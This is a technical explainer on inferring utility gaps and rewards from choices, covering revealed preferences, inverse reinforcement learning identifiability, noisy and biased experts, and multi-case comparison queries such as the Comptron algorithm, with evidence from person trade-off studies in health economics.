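
Even perfect predictions would not reveal the utility gaps. A shopper who maximizes $v$ buys the same things as one who maximizes $v^2$, provided $v$ is never negative. If three bundles have utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for the first shopper, the gaps between them are equal. For the second shopper the utilities are 1, 4 and 9, so the gaps are 3 and 5.

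An assumption about the form of the utility can settle this. Zadimoghaddam and Roth first assume that it is linear, so that every kilogram of a good adds the same amount. If the shopper buys more of good $i$ than of good $j$, then $i$ must offer at least as much value per dollar, which means that

$$\frac{v_i}{v_j} \ge \frac{p_i}{p_j},$$

where $v$ is the value of a kilogram and $p$ its price. Suppose a shopper buys only apples when they cost three times as much as pears, and only pears when apples cost five times as much. A kilogram of apples is then worth between three and five kilograms of pears. A learner that packs a kilogram of pears where the shopper wanted apples loses the equivalent of two to four kilograms of pears.

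Their algorithm keeps such an upper and lower bound for every pair of goods. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about $n^2/\delta$ purchases for $n$ goods to correctly predict all but a share $\delta$ of future trips. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, reduced this to about $n/\delta$. With ten goods and a 5% error rate, these formulas give 2,000 and 200 purchases.

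If the assumed form is wrong, the purchases will sometimes, but not always, show it. If a shopper buys apples when they cost three times as much as pears, but buys pears when apples cost only twice as much, no linear utility fits both choices. But suppose a household on a small budget never buys more than two kilograms of apples and has no use for a third. A linear utility can fit all its purchases and still value ten kilograms of apples at 30 to 50 kilograms of pears.

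More flexible forms reduce this risk but don't remove it. PEARL, an algorithm from *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (2025), represents the utility with a concave neural network, which can capture how the price of one good affects demand for another. It outperformed its benchmark on synthetic data, where the researchers knew the true utility. A good fit to real shoppers' choices would not be evidence that their utility is concave, because of Afriat's theorem.

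When the learner has the right formula for the shopper's utility, learning to predict the shopper also limits how much utility the learner's mistakes lose. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan (2020), in *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences*, consider a learner that knows the formula except for some unknown numbers and revises its estimate after each purchase. One loss they study is the true utility the shopper would lose by buying what the learner predicts. They prove that, when the observations have no noise, their method limits this loss along with the usual measures of prediction error. Their learner can recommend anything that the shopper could buy.

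### A detour around a vase

Trade-offs can also arise without prices. Suppose a person crossing a room takes three extra steps to avoid knocking over a vase. If the person minimizes total cost, breaking the vase must be at least as bad as taking three extra steps, but it could be as bad as taking four or four thousand.

In a second room, the shortest path again leads through a vase, but the detour is ten steps longer. This time the person breaks the vase, so a broken vase is no worse than ten extra steps. From the two rooms together, a learner can infer that breaking a vase is as bad as taking between three and ten extra steps.

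This range is enough for some decisions. A robot that is too wide to pass a vase without breaking it should take a detour of two extra steps, but should break the vase to avoid a detour of twelve. The learner cannot tell from the range whether a detour of six steps is better than breaking the vase. If the learner could watch the person in a third room with a detour of six and a half steps, the range would shrink by half, and each further well-chosen room would halve it again.

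Longer or more frequent demonstrations in the same room do not have this effect. A person who crosses the first room a thousand times shows only that the vase is worth at least three steps. A fifty-step walk contains fifty decisions, but most show only that the person prefers shorter routes.

The range also holds only if every step is equally burdensome, the person noticed both vases, and the vases are equally valuable. If the second room's vase was a cheap copy, the ten-step limit applies only to the copy, and the first vase could be worth any amount above three steps.

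### Rewards that explain a sequence of actions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* extends this reasoning to sequences of actions. A person moves between *states*, such as positions in a house, by taking *actions*. Each step brings a *reward*, the counterpart of utility, and later rewards count for less, by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. The observer knows where each action leads and tries to infer the reward from the person's policy.

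Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and call the expert's action $a_1$ in every state. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the expert is optimal exactly when every other action $a$ satisfies

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0.$$

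Here $R$ lists the reward in each state and $P_a$ lists the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action $a$. The product $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the expected total reward from each state if the expert keeps taking action $a_1$. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those any other action leads to.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition because it makes every policy optimal, so it can explain any behavior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the same is true of any constant reward.

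Ruling out constant rewards leaves many others. Suppose the expert's own action always has a reward of 0 and every other action carries a penalty. The expert's policy is then optimal for any set of penalties, even if one is 0.001 and another is 1,000, because no policy can total more than 0. If the reward can be any function of state and action, a departure from the expert's behavior can have any positive cost, just as in single decisions. The two rooms with vases narrowed the cost only because the same vase and the same steps appeared in both.

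Ng and Russell dealt with the ambiguity by choosing among the rewards that fit. They favored rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide margin, set a limit on the size of any reward, and subtracted $\lambda$ times the total size of the rewards to keep them small. In the first room, if the vase costs $w$ steps, the expert's route wins by $w-3$, and the score for the unknown cost is

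$$(w-3)-\lambda w = (1-\lambda)w-3.$$

The largest allowed $w$ scores best when $\lambda$ is below 1, and the smallest $w$ that fits the demonstration, 3, scores best when $\lambda$ is above 1. The designer's choice of $\lambda$ and of the upper limit on $w$ therefore determines the estimate, and the demonstration supplies only the lower bound.

### When the remaining ambiguity does no harm

A learner may not need to know the reward exactly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares what a data source leaves unknown about the reward with what a task requires the learner to know. If two rewards would produce the same data, confusing them is harmless if they also lead to the same result in the task. For example, a robot that can do everything the expert can, in the same house, will behave like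 the expert if it maximizes any reward for which the expert's actions are the only optimal ones.

A robot that cannot behave like the expert has to rank policies that all fall short of the optimum. Suppose a house contains two vases, and the expert takes three extra steps to avoid each one, but the robot can avoid only one of them. The demonstrations show that each vase is worth at least three steps, but not which is worth more. Skalse and colleagues raise a related concern about learners that miss the best policy because their search is imperfect. They suggest it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies, not just the best one.

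Demonstrations also provide very little information about states the expert avoids. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in states an optimal expert never visits can take almost any value, as long as they do not make it worthwhile to go there. If a robot breaks a vase by accident, it enters a state that no demonstration includes. The robot cannot learn from the demonstrations whether to stop and sweep up the pieces or carry on with its task.

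Some methods don't need to learn the reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of steps and the number of broken vases. Its algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, although it may never find the true weights, because two policies with the same average features have the same average reward under any weights. For example, if the expert averages 50 steps and no broken vases per trip, a robot that does the same earns the same average reward, however heavily broken vases are weighted.

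The weights matter again if the robot cannot match those averages. Suppose it can either take 56 steps and break nothing, or take 50 steps and break one vase. The first policy is better if a vase is worth more than six steps. A learner that knows only that a vase is worth between three and ten steps cannot tell which policy is better.

### What the frequency of errors reveals

So far, the expert has always chosen the better option. An expert who sometimes chooses the worse one may reveal more. A common model, often called *Boltzmann-rational* choice, assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the better of two options has a utility gap of $g$, the model sets

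$$\log\frac{P(\text{better})}{P(\text{worse})} = \beta g,$$

where $\beta$ describes how reliable the person is. The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of choosing the better option. Someone who chooses it 90% of the time has log-odds of $\log 9$, or about 2.2. At 99%, the log-odds are $\log 99$, or about 4.6. If $\beta$ is the same in both cases, the second gap is about 2.1 times the first. Developers of language models use the same idea to turn people's choices between two answers into scores.

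The ratio depends on the form of the noise. Another standard model adds a normally distributed error to the gap, and the person chooses whichever option then seems better. The table gives the gaps under both models, relative to the gap at a 90% choice rate.

| Share of choices for the better option | Gap under the log-odds model | Gap with normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
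| 99% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 99.9% | 3.1 | 2.4 |

The two models nearly agree about small gaps and disagree more about large ones. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise, such as the constant error rate discussed earlier, reveal nothing about the size of the gaps.

The noise must also be the same in every case. If a person is twice as careful in the second case, so that $\beta$ is twice as high, then choice rates of 90% and 99% imply gaps that differ by only about 5%. A doctor who is tired at night and alert in the morning could therefore appear to care less about patients who arrive at night.

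The learner needs repeated choices in each case, or in cases it can safely treat as the same. An archive with one decision per patient doesn't show how often the expert would choose each option for a given patient. Large gaps are especially hard to measure because errors are rare. If a person makes no errors in 100 choices, the learner can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. That puts the log-odds of a correct choice above about 3.5 but sets no upper limit. Experts are likely to make the most costly mistakes too rarely for the learner to estimate their rates.

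Finally, an expert's choices may vary even when the expert makes no errors. In the earlier traffic example, a driver obeys an officer whose gestures the learner cannot see, and goes half the time. The driver makes the right choice every time, and one of the two possible mistakes would be serious. A learner that treated this variation as noise would wrongly conclude that the driver barely cares whether to go or stop.

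### Noisy experts in longer tasks

The log-odds model has a counterpart for sequences of actions. Cao and colleagues consider an expert who maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, with a known weight $\lambda$ on the bonus. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to Ng and Russell's.) Such an expert takes every action some of the time, and takes better actions more often. The observer knows the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

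$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal{T}(s'|s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{T}(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, and $v$ can be any function of the state. In a house with 100 positions and four actions in each, there are 400 unknown rewards. The four probabilities in each position add up to 1, so they supply only 300 independent numbers, and 100 unknowns remain.

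The missing numbers are how much of the reward comes immediately and how much comes later. Suppose a person usually takes the left-hand corridor, which leads to the kitchen. The person may like the corridor itself or what comes after it. How often they choose each corridor in that house is consistent with either explanation.

In the same house, this ambiguity is harmless even to a robot that cannot copy the expert. Changing $v$ by some function $u$ changes the reward at each step by $u(s)-\gamma u(s')$, on average. Over a whole sequence of steps, the discounted changes are

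$$[u(s_0)-\gamma u(s_1)]+\gamma[u(s_1)-\gamma u(s_2)]+\gamma^2[u(s_2)-\gamma u(s_3)]+\dots = u(s_0),$$

because every term except the first cancels. The total reward of every policy shifts by the same amount, which depends only on where the robot starts. The difference between any two policies stays the same. With enough data, an expert who is noisy in exactly this way reveals how good every policy is relative to every other. The robot can then choose the best of those open to it. An optimal expert does not reveal this much, which is why Skalse and colleagues find noisy behavior more informative than perfect behavior. They also caution that human demonstrations are rarely either optimal or noisy in the way the model assumes.

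The ambiguity can do harm if the robot works in another house. If the corridor there leads to a cellar, the learner needs to know whether the person liked the corridor or the kitchen. Cao and colleagues prove that the learner can determine the reward up to an added constant if it observes experts who share that reward but act in two sufficiently different environments, or who give sufficiently different weight to future rewards. The second room in the vase example helps in a similar way. If the two environments are almost alike, small errors in the observed frequencies can produce large errors in the estimated reward.

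Skalse and colleagues identify a further difficulty when rewards depend on an action's outcome. Suppose a person who squeezes past a vase breaks it one time in ten, and behaves as though squeezing past is, on average, as bad as walking 4 extra steps. Perhaps breaking the vase is as bad as 40 extra steps. Or perhaps squeezing past is unpleasant, and is as bad as 4 extra steps whether or not the vase breaks. The person would make the same choices either way. For a clumsier robot that breaks the vase half the time, squeezing past is as bad as 20 extra steps on average under the first explanation and 4 under the second. The robot should therefore take a ten-step detour if the first explanation is right but not if the second is, and the demonstrations can't settle which is right. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the robot's actions have different effects from the expert's,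 the average rewards that fit the data can take any value.

### Can a biased expert be easier to learn from?

Systematic errors, like random slips, can carry information. Chan, Critch and Dragan showed in 2021 that a person with a systematic bias can reveal more about a reward than a perfectly rational person, provided the learner models the bias correctly. They represented biases as changes to the equation that defines optimal planning.

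A biased person's choices can reveal more than a rational person's. Suppose one vase is worth 5 steps and another 50, and avoiding either one takes a three-step detour. A rational person walks around both, which shows only that each is worth at least three steps. A person who acts as if each vase were worth a tenth of its true value breaks the first, which seems worth half a step, and walks around the second, which seems worth five. A learner that knows about this bias can infer that the first vase is worth less than 30 steps and the second more than 30. If the robot can protect only one of them, it can now choose the second.

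A learner that assumes the same person is rational will wrongly conclude that the first vase is worth less than three steps. Chan, Critch and Dragan found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring the demonstrations and relying on prior beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the learner cannot discover the bias from the behavior alone.

### A list of possible goals

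Another approach is to list the possible goals in advance. In the work described earlier, Joshi and colleagues assume that the true reward is on a known list $\mathcal{R}$. Researchers more often assume that the demonstrator's policy is on a known list and allow the reward to be anything.

For a demonstrator who is always right, assuming a short list of possible rewards is weaker than assuming a short list of possible policies. Any list of policies can be turned into a list of rewards no longer than the original by counting an answer as correct if the policy might give it. Turning rewards into policies can produce an enormous list. A question with ten correct answers allows 1,023 different choices of which ones to use, and the possibilities multiply with every further question.

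A small example shows why the usual method of training fails. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and the list contains two rewards. Only 0 is correct under the first reward, while both answers are correct under the second. The first is the true reward, so every demonstration is a 0. Now consider a policy that answers 0 to the recorded questions and 1 to all others. It gives the demonstrations the highest possible probability, and all its answers are correct under the second reward, but it gets every new question wrong.

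The algorithm that Joshi and colleagues propose starts by giving each reward on the list a weight of 1. For each question, it adds up the weights of the rewards that count each possible answer as correct, and chooses the answer with the largest total. After it receives the demonstrated answer, it discards every reward that counts that answer as wrong. It then doubles the weight of every remaining reward that counts the algorithm's own answer as wrong, even though the demonstration does not reveal whether that answer was wrong. In the example, both rewards count 0 as correct and only one counts 1 as correct, so the algorithm always answers 0.

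With 1,000 rewards on the list, this algorithm makes at most nine mistakes, however many questions it gets. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true reward, which the algorithm never discards. The total weight starts at 1,000 and cannot grow. The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one, so the algorithm discards at least as much weight as it adds. Ten mistakes would raise the true reward's weight from 1 to 1,024, more than the total.

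For a learner trained on $m$ demonstrations, a version of the algorithm falls short of an optimal demonstrator by at most

$$\frac{16\log|\mathcal{R}|+12\log(2/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 rewards, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, this is about 0.015. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, Joshi and colleagues give a weaker guarantee, in which the shortfall relative to the demonstrator shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ in the worst case.

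In the simplest version, a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one has a reward of 0. A policy's average reward is then its accuracy, and every utility gap is 1, as in ordinary classification. This assumption makes all mistakes equally bad, so a misplaced comma that breaks a program and a wrong dose in a medical answer would both lose one point.

The theorem also covers graded rewards between 0 and 1, so long as the true one is on the list. The learner still does not find out which reward is true, but its guarantee holds at once for every reward on the list under which the demonstrations were optimal. This works because the learner can give any answer, so doing well under one of these rewards does not require doing badly under another. With the single cut-off among three clusters, it would have to favor one set of costs over another. The theorem also does not apply to the driver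 who sees the officer's gesture, because it requires a reward that depends only on the question the learner sees and the answer it gives.

Joshi and colleagues published this work at a conference in 2026 and describe it as a theoretical result. A direct implementation stores a weight for every reward on the list, which is impractical if the list contains every possible setting of a neural network's parameters. They hope simpler approximations will work, and they leave open which list a developer should use when training a language model.

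## How much do comparisons across several cases recover?

A learner can ask an expert questions instead of making more assumptions about them. The easiest questions concern a single case, such as whether to treat a particular patient or send them home. Answers to such questions, however many, can't show how much is at stake for one patient compared with another. Bhatia and colleagues proved that answers to questions about several cases at once can show this, and worked out how precisely they can do so.

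### What comparisons within one case leave out

When there are more than two options, questions about a single case add information that a record of decisions lacks. Suppose a doctor can immediately treat a patient with chest pain, keep the patient under observation, or send the patient home. The record shows only that the doctor treated the patient. If the doctor also says that observation would have been better than sending the patient home, the learner knows which of the two possible mistakes is worse for this patient.

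The learner still doesn't know how bad either mistake is. The doctor would rank the three options the same way whether their utilities were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 or 0.009, 0.005 and 0.001. This is true for every other patient too, and the scale can differ from one patient to the next. The rankings are therefore consistent with any view about which patients matter most. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) identifies the same problem in the training of language models.

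Having people rank more actions at once does not help. A ranking of ten actions contains 45 pairwise comparisons, but all of them are about the same case. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) estimates how much better one action is than another from such rankings by assuming a particular form of noise, an extension of the log-odds model described earlier.

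### Comparing decisions in two cases at once

Bhatia and colleagues define a *k-comparison* as a question about $k$ cases $x_1,\dots,x_k$, which may include repeats. The learner proposes two lists of decisions for these cases, $y$ and $y'$, and asks the expert which list has the higher total utility. In symbols, the question is whether

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} u^*(x_i,y_i) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} u^*(x_i,y'_i).$$

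A 1-comparison is the ordinary question about one case. A 2-comparison can settle which of two cases matters more. Suppose that under the first list a car reads a stop sign correctly and misreads a postbox, and under the second it misreads the stop sign and reads the postbox correctly. The first total minus the second is

$$[u^*(\text{sign},\text{right})+u^*(\text{postbox},\text{wrong})]-[u^*(\text{sign},\text{wrong})+u^*(\text{postbox},\text{right})],$$

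which equals $u_{\mathrm{gap}}(\text{sign})-u_{\mathrm{gap}}(\text{postbox})$. The expert therefore prefers the first list exactly when the stop sign has the larger gap.

One such answer is enough in the earlier traffic example. The learner there cannot see the officer's gesture and must either always go or always stop, so it only needs to know which of the two mistakes is worse.

Some records already contain answers to 2-comparisons. Suppose a specialist has 30 beds for 50 patients who need intensive care, and fills them to get the highest total utility. Each admitted patient must then have at least as large a gap as each patient turned away, because otherwise swapping the two would raise the total. The record of the 30 admissions therefore contains the answers to 600 such comparisons. If one admitted patient needed as much nursing as three of those turned away, the record would also contain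 the answer to a 4-comparison.

The learner sometimes needs to know how much larger one gap is than the other. Suppose the officer holds cars back only 5% of the time. If going when held back has gap $g_1$ and stopping when waved on has gap $g_2$, then "always go" loses $0.05g_1$ on average and "always stop" loses $0.95g_2$. "Always stop" is therefore better only if $g_1$ is more than 19 times $g_2$. A 20-comparison can show whether this holds by comparing one case of going when held back with 19 cases of stopping when waved on.

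### How Comptron measures the gaps

Bhatia and colleagues turn such questions into an algorithm called Comptron. It starts with $n$ recorded cases and an expert who always answers correctly. With two options per case, it works as follows:

- For each case, it asks a 1-comparison to find the better decision.
- It finds the case with the largest gap by comparing two cases at a time and keeping the one with the larger gap.
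- It estimates every other gap as a fraction of the largest, by weighing $k/2$ copies of the case against different numbers of copies of the largest one.

The last step begins with an estimate of 1, since no gap can exceed the largest. Each question halves the range in which the true fraction could lie, and the estimate is always the upper end of that range. In round $t$, if the current estimate is $\hat g$, the algorithm asks whether $k/2$ copies of the case outweigh

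$$\frac{k}{2}\left(\hat g-2^{-t}\right)$$

copies of the largest. If they don't, the estimate falls by $2^{-t}$.

With $k=8$, a case whose true gap is 0.3 of the largest takes two rounds.

| Question | Totals, in units of the largest gap | Answer | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do 4 copies outweigh 2 of the largest? | 1.2 against 2 | No | 0.5 |
| Do 4 copies outweigh 1 of the largest? | 1.2 against 1 | Yes | 0.5 |

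The first answer shows that the fraction is at most 0.5, and the second that it is at least 0.25. The estimate stays at 0.5, which is 0.2 too high. In general, the final range has a width of $2/k$ (0.25 here), so no estimate is off by more than $2/k$ of the largest gap.

Each question is a $k$-comparison. In the first round, one list has the right decision in the four copies of the case and the wrong decision in the two copies of the largest case. The other list has the reverse. The two unused places can hold any case, with the same decision in both lists.

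Using the midpoint of the final range, 0.375 in this example, would halve the largest possible error. Using the upper end instead ensures that the estimates are never too low, as required for the version of the excess-risk bound that depends on how often the best allowed rule disagrees with the expert.

When $k$ is a power of 2, Comptron requires $n+(n-1)\log_2 k$ questions. For 1,000 cases, this is 3,997 questions with $k=8$ and 6,994 with $k=64$. Doubling $k$ halves the possible error and adds only about one question per case, but every question in the last step involves twice as many copies.

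The estimates can be too coarse to be useful when $k$ is small. With $k=8$, no estimate can be lower than 0.25. If a misread postbox has a true gap of 0.05 and a misread stop sign has a gap of 1, the learner will treat four misread postboxes as equal to one misread stop sign, instead of twenty. It would then misread the stop sign to avoid misreading five postboxes. With $k=64$, the estimate for a postbox is 0.0625, so the learner would treat sixteen misread postboxes as equal to one misread stop sign.

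After estimating the gaps, the learner chooses the allowed rule with the lowest total estimated loss on the recorded cases. It still doesn't need to know the gaps in other cases or the absolute size of the largest gap.

By the excess-risk bound given earlier, the estimates add at most $2r/k$ to the sampling error, where $r$ is the share of recorded cases in which the chosen rule and the best allowed rule differ. With $k=64$ and $r=0.2$, this is about 0.006.

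### When some answers are wrong

A single wrong answer can spoil an estimate. If the expert wrongly says that four copies of the case above outweigh two of the largest, the learner will place the fraction between 0.5 and 1. Bhatia and colleagues address this with a version called Rob-Comptron, which asks each question $J$ times and takes the majority answer.

They assume that the probability of a wrong answer is always below some limit $\eta<1/2$, and that repeated answers are independent. A standard inequality then shows that the majority is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2J(1/2-\eta)^2}$. To get all $Q$ questions right with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

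$$J \;\ge\; \frac{\log(Q/\delta)}{2\,(1/2-\eta)^2}.$$

Suppose the expert is wrong at most 20% of the time. For 1,000 cases with $k=8$ and 95% confidence, 63 repeats per question are enough, or about 252,000 answers in all. If the expert is wrong up to 40% of the time, each question would need 565 repeats. If larger questions are no harder for the expert, raising $k$ to 64 increases the repeats only from 63 to 66.

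This way of modeling errors is common in the study of optimization by comparisons. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (2026) calls it the bounded-error model. Each answer is correct with at least a fixed probability, however close the two options are, so a majority vote over enough answers is almost perfectly reliable. But someone who is asked the same question 63 times will mostly repeat their earlier answer from memory. Asking 63 experts once each avoids this problem, but it works only if they all have the same utilities.

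People are more likely to be wrong when the options are nearly equal. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) models this by adding a random error to the difference in utility before the person answers. Choices between nearly equal options are then nearly random, so no fixed number of repeats is enough to reliably identify the preferred option in every pair.

Mistakes of this kind usually have little effect on Comptron's estimates, because the expert is likely to be wrong only when the two sides being compared are nearly equal. Suppose a case's gap is 0.49 times the largest gap, and the expert wrongly says that four copies of the case outweigh two copies of the one with the largest gap. The expert then correctly says that four copies do not outweigh three, and the estimate ends at 0.75. It is off by 0.26, just over the guaranteed limit of 0.25. Likewise,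 if the expert picks the wrong case as the largest because two gaps are nearly equal, the unit of measurement hardly changes.

### Why no method can beat 1/k

Even if the expert never makes a mistake, questions about at most $k$ cases cannot reveal every difference that matters. Bhatia and colleagues prove this for every $k \ge 2$ with a two-point construction, which compares two possibilities that give the same answers. A simple version has one common case and one rare case. The learner must choose between rule A, which is right only in the common case, and rule B, which is right only in the rare one.

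The gap in the rare case is 1. The gap $g$ in the common case is either $1/k$ or almost zero. Consider any $k$-comparison, and let $a$ be the number of copies of the common case in which the first list is right minus the number in which the second list is right. Let $b$ be the same difference for the rare case. The expert's answer depends only on the sign of

$$a\,g+b, \qquad\text{where } |a|+|b|\le k.$$

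If $b$ is zero, the sign matches that of $a$ for both values of $g$. If $b$ is not zero, then $|a|$ is at most $k-1$, so $|a|g$ is at most $(k-1)/k$, which is less than 1. Since $|b|$ is at least 1, the sign matches that of $b$ for both values of $g$. Every $k$-comparison therefore has the same answer whether $g$ is $1/k$ or almost zero.

The two rules can still differ in value. Suppose the rare case comes up with probability $1/(2k+1)$, which is $1/17$ when $k=8$.

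| Gap in the common case | Average loss of rule A | Average loss of rule B |
|---|---|---|
| $1/8$ | $1/17$ | $2/17$ |
| Almost 0 | $1/17$ | Almost 0 |

Rule A is better by $1/17$ in the first row, and rule B is better by almost $1/17$ in the second. As in the traffic example, the learner can do no better than toss a coin, so its worst-case excess risk is at least about $1/34$, or 0.029. For general $k$, this bound is about $1/(4k+2)$. More records or more questions would not reduce it, but a single 10-comparison would, because nine copies of the common case outweigh one rare case in the first row but not in the second.

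Comptron would choose rule A in both rows, so its worst-case excess risk here is about 0.059. Its general upper bound is 0.25 when $k=8$, more than eight times the lower bound. Both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/k$, but they don't determine how much a better algorithm could reduce the risk for a given $k$.

### Getting more from small questions

On many problems, comparisons across even a few cases can do better than the worst case. In the earlier example with three equally large clusters of cases and a single cut-off, every allowed rule gets at least one cluster wrong, and the clusters' gaps are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With $k=2$, Comptron has no halving rounds, so it sets every estimate to 1 and cannot choose among the three rules. But 2-comparisons are enough to find the cluster with the smallest gap, and the best rule is the one that gets only that cluster wrong.

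Bhatia and colleagues also give an *instance-optimal* estimator, which adapts to the particular cases and rules at hand instead of guarding against the worst possible problem. It collects answers to every possible $k$-comparison of the recorded cases, then chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case excess risk across all utilities that fit those answers. With $k=2$, it finds the best rule in the three-cluster example.

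The number of questions is on the order of $n^k$. For 1,000 cases, this is about a million when $k=2$ and about $10^{24}$ when $k=8$. The learner must then search through every rule and every pattern of gaps that fits the answers, which may itself be computationally hard.

For two options and $k=2$, the learner can get the same information from far fewer comparisons. The answers to all the 2-comparisons depend only on which decision is better in each case and on the order of the gaps, and sorting 1,000 gaps takes fewer than 10,000 well-chosen comparisons. For larger $k$, the answers depend on many different combinations of cases, and no similar shortcut is obvious.

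### Do utilities add up across cases?

A $k$-comparison reveals the gaps only if the expert judges a group of decisions by adding up their utilities. That assumption can fail when mistakes interact. A user may not mind if a spam filter loses one message a month, but may stop trusting it after it loses ten. Comparing one serious error with ten minor ones would then overstate how bad each minor error is on its own. The learner's objective makes the same assumption, because it is an average over cases. If mistakes interact strongly, even perfect estimates of the individual gaps will not identify the best rule.

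No published experiment seems to test $k$-comparisons directly. The closest evidence comes from the *person trade-off*, a method used in health economics. Researchers ask how many people would have to receive one treatment for that to be as good as giving another treatment to, say, 100 people. Like Comptron, the method infers the relative value of two outcomes from the numbers at which they balance.

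In *Trading people versus trading time* (Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues, 2005), people thought aloud while they answered such questions. One group of 20 compared curing severe shortness of breath in 100 people with curing moderate leg pain in a larger number. The median answer was 650, which makes the gap for leg pain about 0.15 of the gap for shortness of breath. But about a quarter of the group thought everyone with shortness of breath should be cured before anyone with leg pain. One woman said she would cure the hundred even if that left six billion people with leg pain.

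If utilities are additive, a positive gap for leg pain would have to be absurdly small to fit that answer. Comptron would not detect the problem. The woman would say in every round that the leg pain does not outweigh the shortness of breath, and the estimate would end at $2/k$, which is 0.25 with $k=8$ and 0.002 with $k=1{,}000$. The result would therefore depend on the size of the questions instead of on her values.

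People may also consider fairness when they compare groups. When another 22 participants compared saving the lives of previously healthy people with saving the lives of people with paraplegia, 91% valued the two groups equally. When the same participants compared two friends, one of whom had paraplegia and would live longer, 25% gave answers that implied equal value. Concerns such as equality and discrimination came up for 68% of the participants when they compared groups, and for 5% when they compared the friends. A designer would have to decide which of these judgments the learner should follow.

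Another test of adding across cases is whether the answers are consistent. If treating one person in state A is as good as treating ten in state B, and treating one in state B is as good as treating ten in state C, then treating one in state A should be as good as treating 100 in state C. This consistency would help a learner, because it could combine two comparisons involving 11 people each instead of asking for one involving 101.

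People's answers often fail this test. Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004), in *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses*, found the person trade-off method promising but its inconsistency unsatisfactory. Baron and Ubel, in *Types of inconsistency in health-state utility judgments*, found that a ratio that should equal the product of two others tends to be too high. For example, someone might value C at a tenth of B and B at a tenth of A, but C at a twentieth of A instead of a hundredth. A learner that used the direct comparison of A and C would then give C five times as much weight relative to A as one that used the two comparisons with B.

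Averages may be more reliable than individual answers. In *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, Dolan and Tsuchiya (2003) asked members of the public to choose between patients of different ages. Very few people gave answers that were consistent in size. But after the researchers excluded people whose answers were not even consistent in order, the results suggested that the average answers would be consistent in size. This somewhat supports asking many experts instead of one. However, if the experts have different values, their average answer may not match the values of any one expert.

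Doctor, Miyamoto and Bleichrodt (2009), in *When are person tradeoffs valid?*, worked out assumptions that would justify the usual applications of the person tradeoff method. Their experiment found only limited support for these assumptions. The participants were 113 students in Los Angeles and Rotterdam, according to *The Development of a Utility Basis for the Person Tradeoff (PTO) Measure* (2009).

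All these studies concern human health, where people have strong views about fairness. An expert may find it easier to add up misfiled invoices or misread postboxes. How far the problems carry over to such tasks is an open question.

### Can people weigh many cases at once?

Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that questions with a larger $k$ allow more accurate learning but are harder for people to answer. Comptron's questions are fairly simple because, even with $k=64$, the expert needs to think about only two kinds of case, such as 32 patients like this one against 16 like that one. The instance-optimal estimator would need answers about up to 64 different patients at once.

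Fang, Su and Wu (2025) show that ordinary people can answer questions much like Comptron's in *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*. They surveyed 500 Chinese adults about pairs of health programs. One program might give 100 people one extra year of healthy life each, and the other might give a smaller group ten extra years each. After each answer, the survey changed the size of one group, usually by halving the remaining range, until the respondent found the two programs about equally good.

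Fang and colleagues classify 79% of respondents as non-maximizing, meaning that they did not simply favor the program that added more years in total. These respondents could still have been adding across people. Someone who thinks one extra year is worth more than a tenth of ten extra years can add and still prefer to give 100 people a year each. To estimate the value of a gain of each size, Fang and colleagues assume that a program's value is the value of one person's gain multiplied by the number of people. Their results therefore show that people can complete this kind of task, but do not test whether utilities add up.

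The survey took 20 minutes on average and contained five of these tasks and some background questions. At up to four minutes per task, one person would need up to 67 hours to place 1,000 gaps, and longer if tasks were repeated to correct for noise. About half of the respondents answered again two weeks later. Their answers were stable for small health gains but much less so for gains of 20 or 50 years, where a standard measure of agreement was below 0.5 (1 is perfect agreement).

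Repeating a question doesn't remove errors that always go in the same direction. In Fang and colleagues' survey, the answers depended partly on the highest number respondents could choose. Damschroder and colleagues note that when an interviewer changes the numbers step by step, the result depends on whether they go up or down. Experts who all see the same sequence of questions may share such a bias, and the majority would then be wrong too.

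A more basic problem for large $k$ is that the theory assumes the same error rate for questions of every size. Suppose a case's gap is half the largest. With $k=8$, the expert compares four copies of it with one, two or three copies of the case with the largest gap. With $k=64$, the expert's final questions compare 32 copies, whose gaps add up to 16 times the largest, with 15 or 17 copies of the largest-gap case, a difference of about 6%. With $k=1{,}000$, the difference would be 0.4%.

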